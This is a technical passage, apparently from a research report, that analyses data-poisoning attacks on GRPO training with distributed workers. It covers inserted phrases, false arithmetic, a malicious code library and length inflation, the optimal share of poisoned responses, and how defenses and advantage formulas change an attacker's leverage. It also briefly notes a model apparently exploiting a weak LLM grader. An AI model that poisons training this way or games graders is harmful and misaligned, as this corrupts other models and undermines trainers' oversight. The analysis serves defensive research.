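Even selecting responses by reward breaks the usual guarantees. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PODS changes the distribution of responses and may be unsuitable where training must use a fair sample from the current model. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) also keeps the top and bottom halves by reward, but its proof that the gradient estimate is unbiased covers only the version without this step. Trainers still use the method. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), for example, applies the largest-variance rule to models that call outside tools. If a trainer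 lets its workers down-sample this way, an unusually balanced group is no longer evidence that a worker is dishonest.

Choosing which prompts get more samples also affects learning. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues kept the total number of responses fixed but gave fewer to prompts that already had both correct and wrong answers, and more to the rest. Accuracy was 0.15 to 11.18 points higher than with standard GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. A worker that supplies whole groups for several prompts can secretly make a similar choice. It can keep sampling until its chosen prompts have mixed groups, and submit uniform groups for the others so that they contribute nothing.

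### Adding failures to groups that had none

PODS only removes responses, whereas Yang and colleagues put deliberately wrong ones into all-correct groups. They generated the wrong responses by asking the model to solve the problem like a student with one plausible misconception, avoid mentioning the misconception, and end with an incorrect answer.

The gain over standard GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 model held up across three training runs with different random seeds. Standard GRPO averaged 29.38 (standard deviation 0.41), and training with added failures averaged 32.04 (standard deviation 0.60). The method also helped when only some of the training problems were too easy, adding between 1.81 and 3.09 points at the proportions tested. The evidence is good for Qwen3 but weak for other models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose only from 24.97 to 25.63, a difference about as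 large as the variation between seeds on the small Qwen model.

The wording of the wrong responses mattered as much as their presence. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of producing them: writing one from scratch with the instruction above, continuing the beginning of a solution towards a chosen wrong answer, and changing only the final answer of a correct response.

| Source of the wrong responses | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
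|---|---|---|
| None (standard GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Written from scratch | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Continued towards a wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Correct response with its final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |

The source of the wrong responses doesn't affect the advantages, but on the larger model the best and worst sources differ by almost eight points. Wrong responses made by changing only the final answer left both models with lower average scores than they had before training. Scores fell most on competition mathematics, where the larger model scored 3.96 on the 2025 AIME exam, compared with 27.40 under standard GRPO. But its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 28.00 to 34.80.

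A response with a swapped answer consists almost entirely of sound reasoning, but every token in it gets an advantage of −1.73. Unless the six correct responses contain the same steps, training discourages that reasoning. A worker could cause this with two such responses per group, each with an accurate reward of 0.

### A larger advantage is not always a larger effect

Adding zeros to the list of rewards changes the advantages without changing any text. This helped only the smaller model. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of zeros with the larger model. When k zeros are added to an all-correct group of eight, each correct response has an advantage of √(k/8).

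| Zeros added | Advantage of each correct response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | +0.35 | 36.60 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 32.90 |
| 3 | +0.61 | 35.87 |
| 8 | +1.00 | 32.36 |

Every padded version did worse than standard GRPO, and the one with the largest advantage scored lowest. Yang and colleagues conclude that a larger advantage doesn't help if it fails to distinguish between responses.

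The proof that a baseline adds no bias suggests why. If a model solves a prompt every time, its eight correct responses are a fair sample of everything it writes for that prompt. Multiplying all their gradients by the same number gives an update that averages zero, because the probabilities of all responses must still sum to 1. Only sampling noise remains, which a larger advantage amplifies. If the model fails only occasionally, the average is small but not exactly zero.

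This reasoning assumes a fair sample, so it doesn't protect a trainer against a dishonest worker. Suppose the worker submits six correct responses that all open with the remark about the weather, which the model itself writes once in a hundred responses, and two wrong responses without it. The six correct responses get equal advantages, but the remark is far more common among them than in the model's own output, so training makes it more likely. The size of the advantage matters here because it scales the update from responses the worker chose.

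The experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues didn't include an adversary. Both teams altered the training data to make models more accurate and measured mainly accuracy, so their results don't show how quickly a trait that the reward ignores would spread, or how many responses a worker would need to spread it.

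## Attacks tested on GRPO with shared responses

Blagoev and colleagues had three honest workers train on everything a fourth, dishonest worker submitted. The honest workers' models learned to repeat the dishonest worker's text, even though every reward was correct.

An attacker that knew the answer to a mathematics problem could put anything in the reasoning and have training reinforce it, because the reward depended only on the number in the answer field and all the tokens in a response share one advantage. Blagoev and colleagues argue that rewards for intermediate steps wouldn't prevent this, because such rewards also depend on particular features rather than on every word.

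The experiments trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K, and a coding version of the same model on mathematics questions that it had to solve with a Python program. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 responses each and made one update, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The runs were repeated with five random seeds. The main measure, the attack success rate, is how often the honest models' responses to held-out questions contain the attacker's target.

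### Four attacks

| Target | What the attacker submitted | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | Correct solutions containing "All hail to the thief" | Near 100% of responses within about 40 iterations |
| False arithmetic | Correct final answers with 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equal to 5 along the way | About 90% |
| An unnecessary code library | Correct programs that call the attacker's library | Just over 50% |
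| Length | The longest of its own highest-reward responses | Responses more than twice as long |

The phrase spread under both whole-group and partial-group control. In the first 15 or so iterations, honest models often produced it with a word or two wrong. In another test, the attacker put the nonsense words "Gleeb Glorp Glub" at the start of every sentence. Blagoev and colleagues cite this test as evidence that an attacker can insert almost any text.

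In the false-arithmetic attack, the attacker controlled whole groups of responses. One of the attacker's solutions calculates the cost of milk as 2 × $2 = $5, but then adds $4 for the milk and reaches the right total. The honest models sometimes copied this pattern and sometimes used the 5 and got a wrong final answer. The success rate excludes responses that never combine 2 and 2, and it counts 2 + 2 = 3 as a failed attack, so it understates the damage to the models' arithmetic. Rewards on other problems stayed about the same, so a trainer watching only accuracy could miss the attack.

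The library attack used partial-group control, which let the attacker put its code into every group. The library did only ordinary arithmetic, but the owner of such a library could later change what it does on other people's machines.

In these three attacks, the attacker submitted text that the model would rarely or never have written. The length attack comes closest to pure selection, because honest responses already vary in length and the attacker only had to pick long ones. Longer responses take more compute to generate, so Blagoev and colleagues class this as a denial-of-service attack.

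### How many poisoned responses a group needs

To find the best number of poisoned responses, Blagoev and colleagues assumed that each gets a reward of 1 and every other response in the group gets 0. The combined push of the poisoned responses is then √(p(1 − p)), where p is their share of the group. This peaks at 0.50 when they fill half the group, but a fifth of the group already gives 0.40, or 80% of the maximum, so Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a fifth is enough.

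In the paper's first version, they also trained models under partial-group control, with one, three or six poisoned responses in each group of twelve. The attack had very little success with one poisoned response, but with three or six it succeeded every time in fewer than 20 iterations. This doesn't confirm that poisoning half the group is best, since they tried no larger share and three worked as reliably as six.

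The result for a single poisoned response is also hard to reconcile with the curve. The formula gives pushes of 0.28, 0.43 and 0.50 for one, three and six poisoned responses, so one should have had almost two thirds of the effect of three. The formula assumes that honest responses earn nothing, which may explain part of the gap. If honest workers are right half the time, it gives 0.08, 0.19 and 0.29, and one poisoned response has only 40% of the effect of three.

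Blagoev and colleagues modelled this weakening by drawing the honest rewards from a bell curve and raising its average. As the average rose, the attacker needed a larger share of the group for the same effect, though small shares still had a strong effect at an average of 0.4. With rewards of 0 and 1, three poisoned responses out of twelve have a push of about 0.23 at that average, roughly half their push when all the honest responses fail.

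The best share changes less than the push does. Let x be the attacker's share of the group and h the honest success rate. If all the attacker's responses are correct, then p = x + (1 − x)h, and the push on a trait that only they have is

x · √((1 − p)/p).

The attacker's best share of each group (x) is 0.5 when the honest workers' success rate (h) is 0, about 0.62 when h is 0.5, and approaches two thirds as h approaches 1. An attacker facing strong honest workers should therefore fill somewhat more than half of each group, but its effect on the update will be small whatever share it chooses.

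The same formulas can be used to compare whole-group and partial-group control. With whole-group control, the attacker can fill half of each of its eight groups with poisoned responses and the other half with failures, for a total push of 8 × 0.5 = 4.0. With partial-group control, the attacker controls three responses in each of 32 groups, and the total push depends on how many of the other nine responses in each group are correct.

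| Correct honest responses, out of nine | Push per group | Total over 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

By this derivation, partial-group control is more powerful early in training, when honest models often fail. Whole-group control becomes more powerful once honest workers get seven of their nine responses right, because the attacker supplies the failures itself instead of relying on theirs. The calculation assumes that no honest response has the trait yet. Once every response has it, training no longer pushes the model toward it, and pushes against it only if it causes wrong answers.

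### Content and composition vary together

These experiments show that a dishonest worker can teach a model a trait that the reward ignores, but not how much of the effect comes from the group's composition. Going from one poisoned response to three puts more copies of the text into training and changes the advantage of each copy. The false-arithmetic attack filled half of each group with worthless responses to strengthen the other half, but Blagoev and colleagues didn't compare this with leaving ordinary responses in those places.

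They also never ran the attack without the divisor. Without it, the combined push from an evenly split group is 0.25 instead of 0.50. However, halving every advantage in a batch needn't halve the speed of learning, because they used Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The strength of the push from the attacker's groups relative to everyone else's matters more, and only an experiment could show how much the divisor contributes to that.

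A cleaner test would put the same three poisoned responses in every group and vary only the rewards of the other nine, once with the divisor and once without. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no such experiment. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) comes closest to testing the divisor's effect. Its simulation replaces the language model with 6,000 success probabilities, one per prompt, and trains them for 150 steps in groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the divisor and 0.88 without it. The divisor therefore changes what training favours in this simulation, but the simulation has no attacker and no text in which a trait could spread.

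In the opening experiment of *F-TIS* (2026), two honest Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained together on GSM8K, each supplying whole groups. Both did significantly worse than they would have alone when each was trained on the other's responses as if they were its own. Text from another source can therefore alter training even without an attacker, so a poisoning experiment should also include a comparison with harmless outside text.

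Other recent papers on poisoning study different attacks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) plants a hidden trigger with about 200 poisoned prompts and does not manipulate the choice of responses. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) mentions the attack by Blagoev and colleagues but excludes it because the paper assumes a trusted provider of computing power.

The number of iterations an attack needs may also differ in other training runs. Blagoev and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is 20 times the rate in the noisy-reward experiments described next, and their largest models had 3 billion parameters. An attack on a run with a lower learning rate might need many more iterations, giving the trainer more time to notice it.

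### Random reward errors do far less

GRPO can tolerate a fair number of wrong rewards if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems, with 16 responses to each prompt. In a randomly chosen fraction of groups, they swapped every pass and failure in the test results. They then scored the trained models with the correct tests.

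Late in training, the model with clean rewards averaged 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered this average by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by two. At 40%, the best score during training was 8 points lower than with clean rewards, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. Plesner and colleagues warn against treating 20% as a safe limit, since the 95% confidence interval at that rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

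Their explanation follows from the advantage formula. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If a fraction q of groups are inverted, the average advantage is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A.

At 20%, training still receives 60% of the correct signal on average, and at 40% it receives 20%. At 50% the average is zero, except that the experiment kept a penalty for responses without a code block. (The formula describes the update before clipping, which can disturb it.)

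Errors that change the comparison within a group seem to do more harm. At a 10% rate, inverting whole groups gave best scores of 0.891 for Qwen3 and 0.900 for GLM4, a 9-billion-parameter model. Inverting individual responses at the same rate gave 0.864 and 0.866. The two lower scores come from only three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same for both models.

Random errors weaken the signal without favouring any particular trait. Suppose the remark about the weather is unrelated to whether a response is correct. By chance, it may be more common among the successes in one group and among the failures in the next, and random inversions don't change that balance. Over n groups, chance pushes of equal size add up to roughly √n times one push, while a worker that favours the remark every time gets n times one push. Forty iterations of 32 prompts contain 1,280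 groups, so the totals are about 36 times one push and 1,280 times one push.

A trainer that tolerates 20% random errors therefore may not tolerate 20% dishonest workers. In the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, the reward rule made no mistakes.

Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as graders, whose errors depend on what the response contains. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the grader gave it kept rising. They ran each grader only once and don't claim to know the cause, but the pattern is what you'd expect if the model was learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

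### A penalty and two defenses

The simplest defense Blagoev and colleagues tried was to restore the penalty for drifting from the original model. They repeated the phrase attack under partial-group control with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1. Neither weight gave much protection, and the penalty slowed honest learning. They also considered rejecting responses with unusual rewards, but early in training this would reject the rare successes that an honest model needs to learn from.

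Their first proposed defense is for runs in which every worker has the same model. Each honest worker feeds an incoming response through its own copy and checks whether the model could plausibly have produced each token under the agreed sampling settings. This takes one pass and much less compute than generating a response. In the paper's first version, the defense caught 100% of the responses with the inserted phrase but only 21.5% of those with false arithmetic. After "2 + 2 =", the model gives the token 5 enough probability to pass the check. Exactly reproducible generation would close this gap, but they didn't implement it.

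If workers have different models, an improbable response isn't necessarily dishonest, so the second defense uses Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The judge, which is more than five times as large as the models being trained, checks whether each response is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. Responses it rejects get a reward of 0. In the first version, the judge blocked 91.7% of the responses with the phrase and 95.2% of those with false arithmetic.

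The judge did poorly when it always chose the most likely token, and more random sampling let too many attacks through by chance. In a blog post about the first version, Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they hadn't got the judge to work on code. The current version has a separate prompt for code, which asks the judge to explain its criticism before giving a verdict.

The judge also changes the group's composition, because rejected responses stay in the group with a reward of 0. This usually helps, since training then makes the poisoned text less likely. But a whole-group attacker that supplies its own failures keeps some influence. Suppose it submits six poisoned responses and six worthless ones, and the judge wrongly accepts one of the poisoned responses. That response is now the only success among twelve, so its advantage is +3.32 instead of +1.00. Even after subtracting the effect of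 the five rejected poisoned responses, the net push on the trait is +0.15, compared with +0.50 without a judge. If the judge misses 4.8% of poisoned responses independently of one another, the attacker keeps about 8% of its original push on average.

The judge also wrongly failed some correct answers, and training then discouraged those answers, so the honest models learned more slowly. Blagoev and colleagues tried to avoid a separate judge by letting the model in training judge incoming responses, but that model earned the most reward by accepting everything. They also had models rewrite incoming responses, but the models sometimes copied the malicious text instead of removing it.

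Neither defense stops the length attack, as Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in July 2026. The attacker's own model wrote the long responses, so their tokens are plausible under the first check, and their reasoning is sound, so the judge is unlikely to reject them. Both defenses examine one response at a time, but the attack works by withholding shorter responses.

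## Dividing by the standard deviation: biases, corrections and remaining leverage

Researchers have criticized GRPO's standard-deviation divisor mainly for its effects on honest training. Their corrections were not designed to limit dishonest workers, though some do. However, removing the divisor gives a worker that submits evenly split groups a larger share of the total update in a batch of mostly easy or mostly hard prompts.

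### Extra weight for very easy and very hard prompts

A group's standard deviation is small when nearly all its responses are correct or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard prompts extra weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and called it a question-level difficulty bias. Relative to the gradient of the success rate, a prompt the model solves with probability p gets weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

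This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that, with large groups, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average success rate. On that scale, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 5% counts about three times as much as raising another's from 48% to 52%, although both add four percentage points.

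The same paper estimates the effect from 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. If groups were very large, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total push without the divisor and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difference is smaller because the responses in a small group on such problems often all receive the same reward, and the group then contributes nothing.

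The combined push from a group's responses in GRPO is largest when the group is evenly split, with or without division by the standard deviation. An evenly split group has 2.3 times the push of a seven-to-one split without the division and 1.5 times with it, so dividing narrows the gap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided, such as a group split seven to one. That is true of a single response's advantage but not of the combined push.

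The correction that Liu and colleagues propose, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean and doesn't divide:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes and the main effect was on length, the experiment is weak evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, and the case for a difficulty bias rests on the formula.

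### Noise when rewards barely differ

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes when all rewards in a group are similar. The ceiling of √(G − 1) prevents the advantage from exploding, but dividing by a small standard deviation does amplify noise when rewards are nearly tied.

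Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true quality of a group's responses has a standard deviation of 0.4, the scores' standard deviation is about 0.40, and dividing by it leaves an error of about 0.12 in each advantage. If the true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the scores' standard deviation is about 0.051, and the error in each advantage is about 0.98, so almost all of the advantage is noise. Without this division, the error is 0.05 in both groups.

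In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how the update depends on the spread of rewards. They trained models on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and sorted the prompts into six equal-sized sets by reward variance. The part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the penalties for drift and for too little randomness stayed the same size. The reward gradient was still substantial in the set with the least variance, but it carried almost no useful signal there.

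Wang and colleagues don't attribute this to the divisor, and their analysis uses advantages without one. They prove that the reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation cancels that factor from the bound, so a group whose rewards are nearly equal can produce as large an update as any other group.

Their own remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance and train only on the top ones, which together account for a set share of the total variance. This raised GRPO's average success rate over four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%. But it wouldn't remove a dishonest worker's evenly split groups, because with rewards of 0 and 1 those have the largest possible variance and would always rank first.

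### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of binary events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability.

In the first experiment, a very small simulated model answered questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Under GRPO, it ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't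 divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the divisor | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

This is the clearest experimental evidence against the divisor, because the first two rows differ only in whether they use it. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50% as a yes, all four methods were right about equally often.

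All predictions in a group face the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their rewards depends on what happens. Let t be the event's true probability, r₁ the reward for a prediction if the event happens, and r₀ the reward if it doesn't. With μ and σ for the corresponding means and standard deviations, the prediction's average advantage is approximately

t · (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − t) · (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀.

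When most predictions are above one half, their rewards have a larger standard deviation if the event does not happen (σ₀) than if it does (σ₁). Dividing by the larger σ₀ weakens the penalty for having been too confident.

For example, suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the group predicts 70% while the other half predicts 80%. The 80% predictions score 0.13 higher than the 70% predictions when the event happens and 0.41 lower when it doesn't, so they score about 0.03 lower on average. But because the group has only two reward values, in equal numbers, dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage +1 or −1. The 80% predictions get an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages +0.4, so training favours the wrong prediction.

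A worker that chooses the companions can push the error in either direction. Suppose the true probability is again 70% and a group of four contains predictions of 70%, 50%, 1% and 1%. The two predictions of 1% score so badly when the event happens that σ₁ becomes about four times σ₀, which shrinks the credit the prediction of 70% gets for being right. Its average advantage is +0.32, while the prediction of 50% gets +0.51. Without the divisor, the difference between two predictions' average advantages equals the difference between their average rewards, so the prediction of 70% stays ahead whatever companions the worker picks, as long as it picks them without knowing the outcome.

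### Reasons to keep the divisor

The divisor helps with hard prompts. According to the push formulas, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets 44% as much push as one it solves half the time with the divisor, and 19% as much without it. This is why the hardest prompts in the earlier simulation improved more with the divisor.

GRPO also outperformed Dr. GRPO in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, averaging 67.5% against 55.8%. Nearly all of that gap comes from FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, where GRPO scored 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. The two tied on two of the other three tasks, and Dr. GRPO was slightly ahead on the third. The comparison is weak evidence that dividing by the standard deviation helps, because the gap depends on one task and Dr. GRPO's different treatment of length could also have caused it.

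The divisor is also useful in practice because it makes advantages independent of the reward's units. Without it, a task scored from 0 to 100 gets advantages a hundred times as large as one scored from 0 to 1, unless the trainer rescales the scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct errors that come from using a small group's mean. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct responses to hard prompts still get too small an advantage on average after this division.

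### What a worker can do without the divisor

Suppose one worker supplies all eight responses in a group, each response gets a reward of 0 or 1, and a fraction p of them are correct. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − p, and the advantages of the correct responses, added up and divided by the group size, come to p(1 − p).

| Correct responses | Advantage of each, with the divisor | Advantage of each, without | Combined push, with | Combined push, without |
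|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.75 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | +0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Every advantage is smaller without the divisor, but the worker's leverage still depends on how its groups compare with everyone else's. The only correct response in a group still gets seven times the advantage of a correct response in a group with one failure.

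Near-ties, by contrast, have almost no effect without the division by the standard deviation. The advantage of the response that scores 0.501 beside seven at 0.500 drops from 2.65 to 0.000875, which is negligible next to the advantages in groups whose scores differ substantially.

Without the standard-deviation divisor, splitting a group evenly between successes and failures increases its push by a larger factor. The push without the divisor is the square of the push with it, so the relative gain from balancing is also squared. At a 90% success rate, balancing a large group multiplies its push by 1.7 with the divisor and by 2.8 without it (from 0.09 to 0.25).

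For example, a worker might control one group in a batch of 32 and split it evenly between correct and incorrect responses, while the other 31 groups are honest and 80% correct. The worker supplies 3.1% of the responses but accounts for 3.9% of the combined pushes with the divisor and 4.8% without it, as in Dr. GRPO. If the worker instead promoted a lone correct response, removing the divisor would reduce its group's push from 83% of an honest group's to 68%. Dr. GRPO therefore weakens attacks that promote one response at a time and strengthens those that spread a trait over half a group, which are already the stronger attacks with the divisor.

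Removing the divisor also removes the upper limit of √(G − 1) on an advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no advantage can exceed 1 anyway. But scores from a learned reward model may be unbounded. If the model scores one response 8 points too high in a group of eight otherwise equal responses, that response gets an advantage of 7 instead of 2.65.

Removing the divisor also changes the best share for a worker that controls only part of the group. If the worker fills a share x of the group with correct responses and honest workers succeed at rate h, its push on a trait that only its responses have is x(1 − x)(1 − h). This is largest at x = 1/2 for any h, whereas with the divisor the best share rises towards two thirds as h increases.

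### One divisor for the whole batch

Hu and colleagues still divide by a standard deviation, but they compute it from all the responses in a training batch, often a thousand or more, so one response hardly affects it. They prove that GRPO's estimate is biased when rewards are normally distributed, because a response with an unusual reward raises its group's standard deviation and so shrinks its own advantage.

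REINFORCE++ comes in two versions. The basic one also replaces the group's mean with the batch's mean, so it works even with one response per prompt. Leaving out its penalty for drift, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − batch mean) / (batch std + ε).

The version for reasoning tasks first subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of those differences over the whole batch. (It also subtracts their batch mean, but that is zero because each group's differences sum to zero.)

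The basic version largely stops a worker from inflating a response's advantage by choosing the rest of its group. If 80% of the responses in the other 31 groups are correct, a lone correct response in the worker's group of eight gets +0.53, almost the same as every other correct response in the batch. But the worker no longer needs to include incorrect responses to give correct ones a positive advantage. If it submits eight correct responses that all share a trait, GRPO gives them zero advantage, whereas this version gives each about +0.49. In a batch of hard prompts where honest workers succeed 20% of the time, each of the eight would get about +1.86, and their combined push would be nearly four times the most that GRPO allows. This push is harmful because the worker's responses are not a fair sample. A uniform group from an honest worker would do no harm on average.

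In the version with the group's mean, a uniform group again has no effect, and the worker has little influence on the divisor. The batch variance is the average of the group variances. Suppose the other 31 groups each have a reward variance of 0.16, as when 80% of responses are correct. The divisor is then √(31 × 0.16/32), or 0.394, if the worker's group is uniform. If the group is evenly split, its variance is 0.25 and the divisor is 0.404, about 2.5% higher.

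That small change now affects everyone else's advantages, which a worker controlling whole groups couldn't change under GRPO. A worker that supplies eight of the 32 groups could move the divisor between 0.346 and 0.427, a range of 23%. This would probably have little effect on learning, because the divisor scales all groups alike.

The worker has about as much influence within its own group as under Dr. GRPO, because both methods divide every group in the batch by the same number. In this example, an evenly split group has 1.56 times the push of an honest group, compared with 1.25 times under GRPO. The advantages are back to almost the same absolute size as under GRPO, and a lone correct response gets +2.20.

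Unbounded rewards are more dangerous here. If one of the worker's responses scores 10 points above the other seven in its group, which all score the same, the divisor rises to 0.70 and everyone else's advantages shrink by 43%, while that response gets +12.4. Hu and colleagues also clip rewards to a preset range, which would prevent this if the range is narrow enough.

In honest training, the batch-wide divisor seems to help. Hu and colleagues trained on just 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics exam and tested on the 2025 exam. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training problems, but on the new ones it scored 0% with one attempt and 0.4% with sixteen. REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% on the training problems, and on the new ones it scored 2.5% with one attempt and 40.0% with sixteen. On mathematics problems that required Python tools, the version of REINFORCE++ that uses the group's mean averaged 24.10%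 over five exams, against 22.58% for GRPO, but it also used a different penalty for drift. A much larger study that Hu and colleagues cite found batch-wide normalization only "slightly superior". None of these comparisons included a dishonest worker.

### Limiting outliers within the group

An extreme reward also shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. In a group of 16, as one reward grows without limit, its advantage approaches +3.87 and the other fifteen all approach −0.26, so training no longer distinguishes the better of those fifteen from the worse. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy with one part for rewards and another for token probabilities.

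The part for rewards replaces the mean with a reference value that outliers can't move far. It then passes each reward's difference u from that reference through a bounded map:

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small differences stay almost unchanged, and no difference can exceed κ. Finally, the method divides by the root mean square of the mapped differences, with a small constant under the square root, so the divisor still depends on the group.

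To test it, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scored by a reward model. They shifted one of the 16 scores at a time, without changing the responses, and recomputed the advantages. They didn't retrain any model on the altered scores. The largest shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores, or about 113 times the typical standard deviation within a group. They then measured how much the divisor grew and how much of the original contrast among the other 15 advantages remained.

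| Method | Growth of the divisor | Contrast remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean and standard deviation | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| Robust reference only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust reference and bounded map | 1.9 times | 52.0% |

Replacing only the mean did not improve these measures, because the outlier still enlarged the divisor. When the shift was a quarter as large, the full method kept 52.9% of the contrast, while the standard formula kept 14.5%.

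So the method protects honest responses from one false or unusual score in their group. It does little about the outlier itself, which would still have an advantage of a little over 3 by the formula. The test also didn't include a dishonest worker who reports every reward accurately and only chooses which responses fill the group.

Against that kind of worker, the bounded map may change nothing. Suppose the trainer computes the reference from the whole group and sets its outlier scale equal to κ. The mapped differences then sum to zero, and after the division their squares sum to G, apart from the small constant. When a group contains only two different rewards, only GRPO's advantages meet both conditions, so a lone success in eight still gets +2.65. In the test, Li and colleagues computed the reference from several blocks of the group, which can shift these values somewhat.

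In ordinary training, the full method also reached higher average accuracy than its parent method in all 20 combinations of model, reward and benchmark. In a comparison on one model, the part for rewards added 1.0 point by itself, the part for probabilities added 2.2, and the two together added 4.0.

### Which manipulations remain

The next table shows each correction applied to the same groups of eight. The batch-wide column uses the version with the group's mean and assumes 31 honest groups that are 80% correct. The bounded-map column assumes a single block and the constants from the contamination test.

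| Worker's group | GRPO | No divisor | Batch-wide divisor | Bounded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct response, seven wrong: advantage of the correct one | +2.65 | +0.875 | +2.20 | +2.65 |
| One wrong response, seven correct: advantage of the wrong one | −2.65 | −0.875 | −2.20 | −2.65 |
| Four correct, four wrong: push relative to an honest group | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| One response at 0.501, seven at 0.500: advantage of the first | +2.65 | +0.0009 | +0.002 | +0.83 |
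| One response at 0.6, seven at 0.2: advantage of the first | +2.65 | +0.35 | +0.89 | +2.65 |
| One response at 0.6, seven at 1.0: advantage of the first | −2.65 | −0.35 | −0.89 | −2.65 |

Removing the divisor or computing it over the batch practically eliminates the near-tie attack. Both changes also weaken the sign reversal in the last two rows, but a worker can still choose whether training reinforces or suppresses the response that scored 0.6. The divisor is always positive, so it changes only the size of an advantage. The sign depends on the baseline, which the worker sets by choosing the responses in the group.

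## Subtracting the group mean: biases, replacements and remaining leverage

Suppose a response scores 0.6 and the other seven in its group score 0.5 each. The mean is 0.5125, so the response's advantage before any division is +0.0875. If a worker replaces two of the other seven with responses that score 1.0, the mean rises to 0.6375 and the original response's advantage falls to −0.0375.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the group mean, mostly to improve honest training. Each is tested below on the same two groups. Advantages in this section omit the divisor unless noted.

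### When a baseline leaves the average update alone

A baseline computed from other responses is itself random, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias needs an extra condition. If the baseline b and the response y are independent given the prompt, the average of their product splits into two factors:

E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[b] · E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[b] · 0 = 0.

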